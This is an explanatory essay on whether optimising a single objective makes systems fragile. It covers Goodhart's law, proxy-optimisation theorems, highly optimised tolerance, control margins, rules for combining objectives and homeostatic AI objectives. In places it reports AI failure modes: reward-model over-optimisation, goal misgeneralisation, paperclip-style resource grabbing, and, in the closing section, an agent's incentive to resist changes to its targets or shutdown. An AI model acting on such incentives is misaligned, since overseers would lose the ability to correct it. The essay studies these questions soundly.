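# Robustness and fragility under single-objective and multi-objective optimisation

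## The claim and the terms it uses

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. A poultry breeder optimises by keeping only the hens that lay the most eggs. An AI company optimises when it trains a neural network to make as few errors as possible, by adjusting the millions or billions of numbers that determine the program's behaviour. Writers in biology, engineering and AI safety often claim that optimising for one thing alone produces fragile systems, which do well on the chosen measure but fail when something unforeseen happens. They usually propose optimising for several things at once, or accepting a result that is good enough.

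Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the argument for AI in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to produce every sort of intelligence. Silver and his co-authors imagined a machine that earns one point for each round pebble it collects, and that might learn to read the tides, use vehicles and even build a pebble-collecting corporation to earn more. Vamplew and colleagues thought this looked alarmingly like the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They preferred systems that stop once a result is good enough or that keep several objectives separate. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) still opens its review of earlier work with this disagreement, and highlights the more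 practical objection that even if one number could represent the behaviour people want, whoever specifies it may have to know the right trade-offs in advance.

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by the physicist Carlson and the control theorist Doyle, reaches a related conclusion about engineered and living systems. They found that when design or natural selection tunes a system for high output despite particular hazards, the system tolerates those hazards but is hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated changes. Unlike in the popular version of the claim, the objective in their model already counts losses from the known hazards, so the fragility does not come from ignoring safety altogether.

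The popular claim bundles together four statements:

1. Maximising one objective produces fragility.
2. Adding objectives produces robustness.
3. Satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets set thresholds, produces robustness.
4. Biological evolution is evidence for these statements where AI is concerned.

Each of these claims can be true or false separately. Even if breeding hens for egg number alone makes them sickly, breeding for egg number and shell colour might do no better, since health is still missing from the list. A threshold helps only if somebody thought to set one for the thing that later goes wrong. Evolution could also be a poor guide to machines even if experiments on machines confirmed all the other claims. This last point comes up in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, where one character offers human evolution as empirical evidence and the other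 complains that she had hoped for evidence about AI.

Evolution is also hard to classify. Vamplew and colleagues describe it as having one objective, reproductive fitness, but producing animals with many drives, such as hunger, thirst and social bonding. Whether fitness is an objective at all is disputed. Anyone who cites evolution for or against single-objective optimisation has to say whether they are counting the objectives of the process or those of the animals.

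### Objectives, weighted sums and thresholds

An objective, then, is the quantity by which a selection or training process ranks candidates or adjusts them. A trait is any measurable property of an organism or system, whether or not anything selects for it. Take a buyer who must choose between three designs of delivery van, with scores out of ten for speed and durability:

| Design | Speed | Durability | Sum with 0.8 on speed, 0.2 on durability | Sum with 0.5 on each |
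|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

A buyer who maximises speed picks van A. Durability is a trait of the van but not part of the objective, so A's durability score of 1 doesn't affect the choice. The buyer may want years of reliable deliveries, but use speed as the objective because a test track can measure it. In that case speed is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the buyer wants.

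A buyer who asks for at least 6 on both scores picks B, but having two objectives does not by itself prevent an extreme choice. The buyer could instead maximise a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on durability, A wins again, with 8.2 against 7.0 for B and 2.8 for C. If *w* is the weight on speed and 1 − *w* the weight on durability, A scores 1 + 9*w* and B scores 7 whatever the weights, so A wins whenever *w* is above two thirds. By the same arithmetic, C wins whenever *w* is below one third.

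For some sets of options, no weights will produce a compromise. If B is replaced with a van that scores 5 on both objectives, either A or C totals at least 5.5 for any *w*, so the balanced van never wins. Vamplew and colleagues count this among the known limits of weighted sums. Another question is whether a gain on one objective should be allowed to make up for a loss on another. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) accept a single score where the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately open to trade-offs. Speed and durability in a van probably qualify. Zhou and colleagues think an AI system's helpfulness and its users' privacy do not, because no amount of help makes a privacy violation acceptable.

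Another approach is to keep the scores separate. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An option that nothing dominates is Pareto-optimal, and all such options together form the Pareto front. A, B and C are all on the front, since moving from any of them to another improves one score and lowers the other. A fourth van, D, with 6 on both, is not on the front because B scores higher on both. The Pareto test therefore rules out D but keeps both extremes. Choosing among the remaining options requires information about people's preferences, and Hayes and colleagues worry about who supplies it. For a reservoir that has to provide power and irrigation without flooding anyone, engineers who assign the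 points in advance are guessing at the government's preferences.

Herbert Simon explains his term "satisficing" in his Nobel lecture (1978). A decision maker who does not know all the alternatives has to search for them. They set an aspiration, a level that would be good enough, and take the first option that reaches it. Aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. Simon offered this as an account of how people can choose with incomplete information and a reasonable amount of calculation. He did not present it as a way to achieve robustness, and nothing in the definition implies that it is one. A van buyer with thresholds of 6 who sees D before B will buy D, even though D is worse on both counts.

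In practice, people often combine maximising with thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes machine-learning developers who maximise one metric, such as a classifier's accuracy, and set thresholds for others, such as its running time and false-alarm rate. Applied to the vans, this method could mean choosing the fastest one with a durability of at least 6, which is B. A homeostatic objective has a target value, as body temperature does, and too much is as bad as too little.

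### Four kinds of robustness

Robustness means keeping a stated function under a stated disturbance, and fragility means losing it. Neither term means much unless the disturbance is specified. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of the Internet, which is robust to random failures but fragile to directed attacks. People arguing about optimisation mix up at least four kinds of disturbance.

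A car is robust to a changed environment if, without being modified, it starts as reliably at minus 20 degrees as it does in July.

A passenger aircraft that can fly on one of its two engines is robust to internal damage. In an organism, the damage may be a mutation, a change in its genes. Researchers test a neural network for this kind of robustness by deleting part of it and measuring what it can still do.

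Robustness to an error in the objective is less familiar. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to go as fast as possible means as fast as is safe, and relies on the driver not to take the instruction literally. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and at 0 if both turn, because then they collide. If the agent values the collision at 1.0, it will choose the collision, despite agreeing with people about the other three outcomes. AI safety writers who call human values fragile mean that thoroughly optimising a slightly wrong description of what people want can ruin the result. The example shows that such an error is possible, but not how often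 training would produce one.

Finally, robustness can mean that a system keeps pursuing the goal its trainers intended when conditions change. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of this kind of robustness, in which the system competently pursues a different goal in the new conditions. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* recalls an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. Unlike the railway agent, which had the wrong values from the start, the mouse had trainers who rewarded the right thing, but it learned another goal that had always earned the same reward.

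Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. An aircraft that can fly on one engine will still go to the wrong airport if the crew enter the wrong destination. Carlson and Doyle's main illustration is a densely planted forest with firebreaks laid out to suit the places where sparks usually land. It loses little to the fires its planners expected, but a single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through. Similarly, a network that keeps working after researchers delete some of its parts may still do badly on unfamiliar inputs or under a carelessly chosen reward.

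### How selection and training change a system

In selective breeding, a person decides which animals or plants reproduce. Sotala works through a simplified example in which a breeder owns 100 moths and wants them to be lighter in colour. A single gene sets the colour. It has a light and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. At the start, 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark, so 60% of all copies are light. Judging by eye, the breeder lets all of the light moths breed, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of the dark. In the next generation, 67.5% of the copies are light. The population has changed because some moths left offspring and others did not, not because any moth changed colour. Other traits that tend to go with the light version of the gene can spread too. Breeders call a change in a trait they were not selecting for a correlated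 response.

Natural selection works by the same arithmetic without a breeder. When inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave, the versions that leave more become more common. In England, birds ate the peppered moths that were easiest to see. Light moths were well hidden until factory soot blackened their surroundings. Dark moths then spread, and light ones came back when the air cleared. Fitness is the expected reproductive contribution to later generations. If a moth has 300 offspring and 1% of them survive to breed, its fitness is 3. A gene for dark colouring that raises survival by a third of a percentage point increases its fitness to 4. With that advantage, dark moths would go from half of the population to almost 90% in seven generations. Inclusive fitness also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they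 are. Chance also changes gene frequencies, so not every change in a population is due to selection.

Gradient training adjusts a single system, whereas selection sorts a population. A neural network turns an input, such as the first half of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. A formula called the loss scores how wrong the guess was. For each adjustable number in the network, called a parameter, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with new examples. In symbols, each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slopes and η for the step size. If a network has one parameter, currently 0, and a loss of (θ − 3)², the slope at 0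 is −6, so with η at 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and continues towards 3. Zhou and colleagues note that the makers of language models begin with next-word prediction and then train the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but a person or program can score the result. The system, usually called the agent, acts, receives a number as its reward and acts again. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as maximising the expected return, where the return is the total of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A simple method, REINFORCE, has the agent try actions partly at random, then changes the probability of each action according to the return that followed: θ ← θ + αG∇log π(*a*|*s*). Here θ is the agent's adjustable parameters, π(*a*|*s*)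 is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, G is the return and α sets the step size. Doubling the return doubles the step, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

This procedure depends entirely on the reward, which developers of language models often get from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. Its score is a proxy for what people want. Over-optimisation means pushing such a proxy so far that the results get further from what people want while the score still rises. The reward can also be a list of numbers, one for each objective. The designers then need a rule for ranking the lists, and face the same choice as the buyer of the three vans.

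## Theory: how maximising one objective can make a system fragile

Maximising a single objective can make a system fragile through omission or tuning. Omission happens when the objective leaves out something valuable and the optimiser uses it up to get more of what the objective includes. Tuning happens when the objective includes everything that matters, but the optimiser fits the system so closely to the hazards it expects that the system performs badly under others. Adding the missing item to the objective fixes omission but not tuning.

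### Omission

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who wants a robot to improve the world but can describe only part of what they care about. The world has L attributes, and the person wants more of each. A function U combines all the attributes into one number, the true value of that state of the world. Resources are limited, so a cost function C rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

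In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a company ranks posts for its users. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The company leaves diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are harder to measure. When they simulated this, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell, ending below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. The best possible ranking scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. If all the attention goes to revenue and engagement, each reaches about 7.1 and the total is only 14.1.

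Suppose a school has 8 hours a week to divide between maths (*a* hours) and music (*b* hours). The true value of the timetable is √*a* + √*b*, so the first hour of either subject is worth more than the eighth. The head teacher uses *a* alone as a proxy for this value.

| Timetable (maths, music) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), with 4 hours unused | 2 | 2.83 |
| (6, 2) | 6 | 3.86 |
| (7, 1) | 7 | 3.65 |
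| (8, 0) | 8 | 2.83 |
| (4, 4), the best possible | 4 | 4.00 |

While there are unused hours, adding maths makes the school better. Once they run out, each extra hour of maths replaces an hour of music, and the school's true value falls back to where it started.

The fall in true value depends on several assumptions. Without a limit on hours, maths could grow while music stayed at 2. Diminishing returns also matter. If the true value were *a* + *b*, then (6, 2) and (8, 0) would both be worth 8. If an hour of maths were always worth twice an hour of music, dropping music would be an improvement. The head also has to keep adding maths, since stopping at 6 hours would leave the school better than before. The number of objectives makes no difference, because a head who counted nine subjects out of ten would have the same trouble with the tenth.

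Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. Whether this is disastrous depends on U, and their main theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy by any method eventually brings true value down to any level, however low, provided the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning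 to an acceptable level.

The school example doesn't meet the condition about floors, because music can't go below zero hours. A variation shows how much the floor matters. The true value is now −e^(−*a*) − e^(−*b*), the limit on *a* + *b* is still 8, and *b* can go negative, as a bank balance can. The state (2, 2) has a value of −0.27. Maximising *a* leads to a value of about −1 if the floor for *b* is 0, about −20 if it is −3, and about −22,000 if it is −10.

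In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, which they may not be. Neth also objects that it excludes every value function with a worst possible level, although a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's simpler condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy must end in a state worse than the present one. No timetable without music is worth more than 2.83, so a school that begins with 3 hours of each subject, worth 3.46, meets the condition and will end up worse off. A school that begins with 1 hour of each, worth 2, will end up better off, though still short of the 4 it could have had. Neither Neth's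 results nor the original theorem establishes how soon the harm arrives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work within their model. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. The school would then stop at (6, 2). This is hard in practice because the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is for the person to check on the robot regularly and either revise the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up one thing only to get more of another. The person then puts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the value gained per unit of resources,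 into the proxy. At (6, 2), extra music adds value at a rate of 0.35 an hour and extra maths at 0.20, so the head should switch the proxy to music. Value keeps rising until the two rates are equal at (4, 4). The robot must change things slowly compared with how often the person checks, or it will overshoot. If both remedies are combined, so that the robot trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive and holds the rest constant, it is guaranteed to converge on the best possible state.

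Neth objects that anyone who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need a proxy, and prefers to maximise the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better one. Someone must still notice the decline, which may appear late or have another cause. Using several proxies at once can help, but they can all leave out the same thing.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

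Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summarised as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen into four types.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a university admits students by exam score, and the score is ability plus luck. If ability and luck are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, a student who scores 4 has an expected ability of only 2. In this model, raising the admission cutoff still increases the average ability of admitted students, but by less than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form of Goodhart's law unavoidable for any inexact measure.

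Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind speed relates to height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone who used low-altitude measurements to choose ever higher sites would eventually choose badly. In the school's timetable, the relationship changes at 6 hours of maths, after which more maths replaces music instead of using spare time. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in progress towards the goal when they train language models hard against a reward model.

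In causal Goodhart, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. This can happen even if the optimiser understood the original relationship perfectly. Building windmills where the wind is strongest can slow the wind, and with enough of them, the wind measurements used to choose the site will no longer be accurate.

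Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

All four variants of Goodhart's law can affect an optimiser with more than one metric. Manheim and Garrabrant use a single metric for simplicity but expect similar dynamics with several. They also represent optimisation as accepting every option that scores above a threshold, so in their model a high enough threshold produces the same problems as maximising.

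### How far the extremal form makes values fragile

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward the idea that human values are fragile. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a general version of it, which he calls value fragility. This is the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly, a future optimised intensely for one agent will be worth very little to the other.

The best formal argument Carlsmith knows of relies on extremal Goodhart, the idea that two value functions may agree closely about the options people ordinarily consider but stop agreeing across the vastly larger set that a very powerful optimiser searches. If that happens, you should expect the world that scores highest on the wrong function to do about as well on the right one as a world picked at random. For most people, that means a dull arrangement of lifeless matter.

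The argument depends on the agreement disappearing, which a small difference in values does not guarantee. The head teacher who counts only maths still ends up with a timetable worth 71% of the best one. Carlsmith gives several kinds of exception. An agent who wants at least one paperclip will be fully satisfied with a world designed by an agent who wants as many as possible. People who care mainly about preventing suffering may not mind a lifeless universe much. An agent that puts some weight on what others want can also leave them well off, especially if they need few resources to be satisfied.

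Carlsmith also thinks that imagining AIs that want paperclips makes fragility look more likely than it is, because paperclips are far from human values. If an AI instead tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly odd idea of what those words mean, it is much less clear how hard it would have to optimise before its behaviour differed radically from what people wanted. The paperclip AI can also always use more resources to pursue its goal, which has no time limit. An AI that could get 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources would have different incentives. Carlsmith leaves open whether a world shaped by many agents with different values would turn out better, and concludes that the existing arguments are not enough to tell when to expect fragility.

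*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the weaker claim that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation from the stronger claim that a single amount is dangerous for every misspecified goal. In the school example, where 2 hours are spent on music, more maths starts to do harm at 6 hours if 8 are available and at 78 hours if 80 are available. Every timetable has a point beyond which more maths is harmful, but no single number of hours is too many for all of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports only the weaker kind of claim, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular AI system has optimised its proxy far enough to cause harm.

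### Tuning to expected hazards

A complete objective can still produce a fragile system. Carlson and Doyle call this highly optimised tolerance, and their forest with firebreaks is one example. Manning, Carlson and Doyle describe a more abstract version in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. Hazard *i* has probability *pᵢ* and causes a loss that depends on *rᵢ*, the resources spent on limiting it. A planner with a fixed budget chooses the *rᵢ* to minimise the expected loss.

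In the simplest case, doubling the resources halves the damage, so the loss from hazard *i* is 1/*rᵢ*. With a total budget of 1, the planner's problem is:

minimise Σ *pᵢ*/*rᵢ*, subject to Σ *rᵢ* = 1

At the best allocation, moving a little of the budget from one hazard to another cannot reduce the expected loss, so the marginal benefit *pᵢ*/*rᵢ*² must be the same for every hazard. Each *rᵢ* is therefore proportional to √*pᵢ*. Since the shares add up to 1, *rᵢ* = √*pᵢ* / Σ√*pⱼ*, and the expected loss is (Σ√*pⱼ*)².

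Suppose a town believes that its next disaster will be a flood with probability 0.99 and a fire with probability 0.01. To minimise its expected loss, it should divide its budget in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities, 0.995 and 0.1, which means spending about 91% on floods and 9% on fires. Its expected loss is then 1.20, against 2 for an even split. But if the probabilities swap, the same allocation has an expected loss of 10.9, while the expected loss of an even split is still 2. An even split is better once the true chance of a fire exceeds about 9%.

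The town may have had both probabilities exactly right at the time, and adding fire prevention as a second objective would not help, because the sum already includes fire losses. The problem is that using fewer resources to protect against rare hazards makes each one more damaging when it does happen. A hazard that is a hundred times rarer gets a tenth of the resources and does ten times the damage.

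Carlson and Doyle saw the same pattern when they designed forests on a 32-by-32 grid. They planted one tree at a time, always in the place that would leave the most trees standing, on average, after a single spark. More than 90% of the grid was still covered in trees after an average fire. In a forest planted at random, yields fall once the trees are dense enough to connect across the grid, because one spark can then burn most of them. The random forest's one advantage is that its losses don't depend on where the sparks land. When sparks fell evenly on a designed forest instead of in the expected places, large fires became more likely than small ones. The designed forest is therefore fragile compared with its own usual performance. Unlike the even split in the town example, though, a random forest would not necessarily have done better under the new conditions.

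Carlson and Doyle emphasise that the model is not a realistic description of any particular system. They argue that it applies widely because computer networks, power grids, living things and many other complex systems share the designed forest's main features, including its highly specialised structure and its mixture of tolerance and hypersensitivity. Failure sizes also tend to follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest, though they consider this the least important shared feature. How well the model's power law matches real fires depends on the version. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a continuous version in which the chance of a fire of at least size *s* falls as *s*^(−3/2). Real forest fires are closer to *s*^(−1/2), which Manning and colleagues get from the version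 with separate hazards. Either way, fire sizes under ordinary conditions are weak evidence about what would happen if conditions changed.

### An optimal controller with no safety margin

In some control problems, engineers can calculate how close the best design is to failure. One example is the linear–quadratic–Gaussian (LQG) controller, which keeps a system steady using noisy measurements, as an autopilot does in turbulence. It estimates the system's state from the measurements, then uses the estimate to choose a correction. The designer chooses the estimator and the correction rule to minimise a weighted sum of the average squared error and the average squared effort spent on corrections, so the design already balances two objectives, accuracy and low effort.

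Engineers knew that if the controller could observe the whole state directly, the system would stay stable even with its corrections at half their intended strength. They call this sort of allowance a stability margin. LQG controllers have to estimate the state, and Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no stability margin holds for all of them.

Doyle's proof is a single counterexample with two state variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which change at these rates:

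d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*

The correction is *u*, and *w* is random noise of intensity σ. The sensor measures only *x*₁, with some noise of its own. The designer minimises the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², where *q* is the weight on accuracy. Now suppose the machinery delivers *m* times the correction that the controller asks for, while the estimator assumes that *m* is exactly 1. Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

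1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0, where *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ) and *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*).

It therefore becomes unstable once *m* reaches 1 + 1/(*df*). If *q* and σ are both 60, then *d* and *f* are both 10, and corrections that are 1% too strong make errors grow. Larger values of *q* or σ reduce the margin further, towards zero. Even when both are close to zero, the margin is only about 6%. In this example, a lower penalty on effort and a higher assumed noise level make the controller more sensitive, although Doyle noted that engineers had often treated both as ways of making a controller less sensitive.

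Doyle's counterexample refutes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that most LQG controllers are fragile. He advised checking the margins of each design, and suggested giving up some of the estimator's accuracy by designing it for fictitious noise. This can work even for his own example. If the designer sets *q* to 1 and designs the estimator for extremely strong noise that affects only *x*₂, the corrections can be about six times too strong before the system becomes unstable.

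### Minimising the worst case

The town and the LQG designer both minimise an average. Robust optimisation still has a single objective, but the designer lists the conditions that might occur (the uncertainty set) and picks the design whose worst result across them is least bad.

If the town wants protection against any combination of flood and fire probabilities, its worst-case expected loss is the larger of 1/*r*₁ and 1/*r*₂. An even split makes that as small as possible. The town then loses 2 whatever the probabilities turn out to be, which is 0.8 more than it would lose on average with the tuned allocation if its forecast were right. It could also choose a smaller list, such as every fire probability up to 5%, and spend about 81% on floods and 19% on fires:

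| What the town minimises | Loss if fires are 1% of disasters | Loss if 5% | Loss if 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, with fires at 1% | 1.20 | 1.59 | 10.85 |
| Worst case, with fires at up to 5% | 1.27 | 1.44 | 5.32 |
| Worst case, with any mix | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The intermediate plan does almost as well as the tuned plan when the forecast is right, and better if fires become somewhat more common. It still does poorly if fires become the main danger. None of the three plans would help with an earthquake, because nobody listed earthquakes and so they get no resources.

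Newman and colleagues tried a less drastic change to the forest model. They kept a single objective but made it risk-averse, so that one large loss counted for more than several small ones with the same total area. A number α sets the strength of the aversion. At α = 1 the planner cares only about average yield, and below zero a total loss is infinitely bad. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield was 0.904 at α = 1, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. Risk aversion therefore lowered the average yield by less than two percentage points, while it eliminated fires that burn everything and made other very large fires much rarer. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. They also conjectured, but did not test, that the risk-averse forest would cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and with sparks in unexpected places, because its largest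 patches are smaller.

Minimising a measure of risk can also make a system fragile. Banks use a measure called value at risk, which at the 99% level is the loss they expect not to exceed 99% of the time. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) proves that minimising value at risk gives results with the poorest possible robustness to errors in the bank's model. Value at risk doesn't measure the size of losses beyond the 99% cutoff, so the optimiser pushes losses just past it. If a bank's model gives a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million and no chance of any other loss, the bank's calculated value at risk is zero. If the true chance is 1.1%, its true value at risk is $100 million.

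## Theory: when several objectives or a threshold add robustness

A designer who adds a second objective must also choose a rule for combining it with the first, and the rule usually matters more than the number of objectives. The delivery vans in the earlier example score (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10) for speed and durability. All three are Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects the balanced van. A buyer who maximises the worse of the two scores would pick it, because its worse score is 5 and the other vans' worse scores are 1.

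### Rules for combining objectives

A concave utility, which makes each extra point on a score worth less than the one before, can also favour the balanced option. If the value of a score is its natural logarithm, (5, 5) is worth 3.2 in total and each extreme is worth 2.3. But a slightly concave utility may not be enough. If the designer raises each score to the power 0.8, the extremes still win by 7.31 to 7.25.

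Another rule sets a target for each score and minimises the sum of the squared deviations. With both targets at 5, (5, 5) has a total of 0 and each extreme has 25 + 16 = 41. A hard constraint could instead exclude any option with a second score below 4. Choosing the highest first score among the rest again gives (5, 5). Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, look for softer versions of maximising the minimum. They start from loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

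The best choice also depends on whether the rule applies to each result or to the average of many. A courier company that buys equal numbers of (10, 1) and (1, 10) vans has a fleet that averages (5.5, 5.5). If the company maximises the worse of its two averages, it will prefer this mixed fleet to one of only (5, 5) vans. A driver who will get one van at random should prefer the (5, 5) fleet, since every van in the mixed fleet scores 1 on one of the two objectives. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI agents in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and note that the two cases may need different algorithms.

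### Mismeasured and missing objectives

Suppose an inspector misreads the second score of the first option as 6 instead of 1. Or suppose a clerk uses the wrong units, so that every second score comes out ten times too high. The rules then select the following options, shown with their true scores:

| Rule | No error | First option misread as (10, 6) | Second scores ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
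| Sum with equal weights | Tie between the extremes | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Sum of logarithms | (5, 5) | (10, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Least squared deviation from targets of 5 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (10, 1) |
| Highest minimum | (5, 5) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Highest first score, with the second at least 4 | (5, 5) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |

The sum of logarithms is robust to the wrong units because multiplying a score by ten adds the same amount to every option's total. The targets are robust to the misreading because a first score of 10 still counts as 5 too many. Neither rule is robust to both errors. Maximising the minimum fails under both, even though it looks like the most cautious rule in the table. A designer who wants a robust rule therefore needs some idea of which measurements are likely to go wrong, and how.

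No rule can take account of an objective that nobody listed, but some rules harm it more than others. In the school from the previous section, pupils start with 2 hours of maths and 2 of music, another 4 hours are free, and the head counts only maths. Maximising maths hours removes music, and so does maximising a concave utility such as their square root, which keeps rising all the way to 8 hours. If the head adds science and maximises the smaller of the two subjects' hours, pupils get 4 hours of maths, 4 of science and no music. But a target of exactly 5 hours of maths uses only 3 of the free hours and leaves music untouched. A target of 7 would take an hour from music, so a target fully protects music only if the free hours are enough to reach it.

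Vamplew, Foale and colleagues point out that, in reinforcement learning, flattening the utility curve does not stop a single-objective agent from trying to maximise utility. They suggest a utility that falls once the return G exceeds a target ω, such as −|ω − G|.

An optimiser under hard constraints often ends up at the limit, like the bank that pushes its losses just past the 99% cutoff. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, still prefer constraints for questions of fairness, except where too many people push at the boundaries. They argue that prohibitions can be more robust than optimising an objective when people disagree, information is poor or somebody is trying to cheat, much as a legal system forbids certain acts without trying to plan everyone's life. They also want whoever sets the boundaries to react quickly.

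### The case for homeostatic objectives

The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas defends targets at length in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, posted in January 2025 with a co-author who goes by Three Laws. The proposal is to give an AI agent many objectives, each with its own target, and to have it maximise

−Σ *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *tᵢ*)²

where *xᵢ* is the current level of objective *i*, *tᵢ* its target and *wᵢ* its weight.

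Pihlakas notes that animals keep their temperature, food intake and social contact within a range, and that too much of any of these harms the need itself. Eating far too much, for example, is bad nutrition as well as a waste of time. Pihlakas thinks this is true of most or all biological objectives, and concludes that it is inaccurate to represent them as quantities to maximise. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips has a reason to stop at 100, while an agent that wants as many as possible never has a reason to stop.

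The next premise is that needs are conjunctive, meaning that all of them have to be met. A double helping of food does not make up for having nothing to drink. A weighted sum, however, allows any shortfall if the surplus elsewhere is big enough. In a later *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, Pihlakas adds that an agent maximising such a sum tends to pursue whichever objective is easiest at the expense of everything else. Squaring the deviations penalises one large shortfall more than several small ones with the same total.

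The argument also relies on diminishing returns. For an agent with 90 paperclips and a target of 100, the next paperclip reduces the penalty by 19, from 100 to 81. The hundredth paperclip reduces it by only 1. As one objective nears its target, the agent gains more by working on others that are further from theirs. Pihlakas accepts that some objectives, such as accumulating money, have no natural target, and would give those concave utilities.

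Pihlakas infers from these premises that the agent will rest once it has met its targets, will avoid extremes and will let people correct it or switch it off. The first two follow fairly directly if the targets are sensible and the agent can tell when it has met them. The third needs further support. An agent that cares about its present targets has some reason to stop people from changing them, because a new target would lead it away from the old one. Pihlakas answers that designers should build in the expectation that targets can change, and that an agent at rest has no strong incentive to resist new ones. The agent's openness to correction would then come largely from that design decision, and Pihlakas says the details still need working out and testing.

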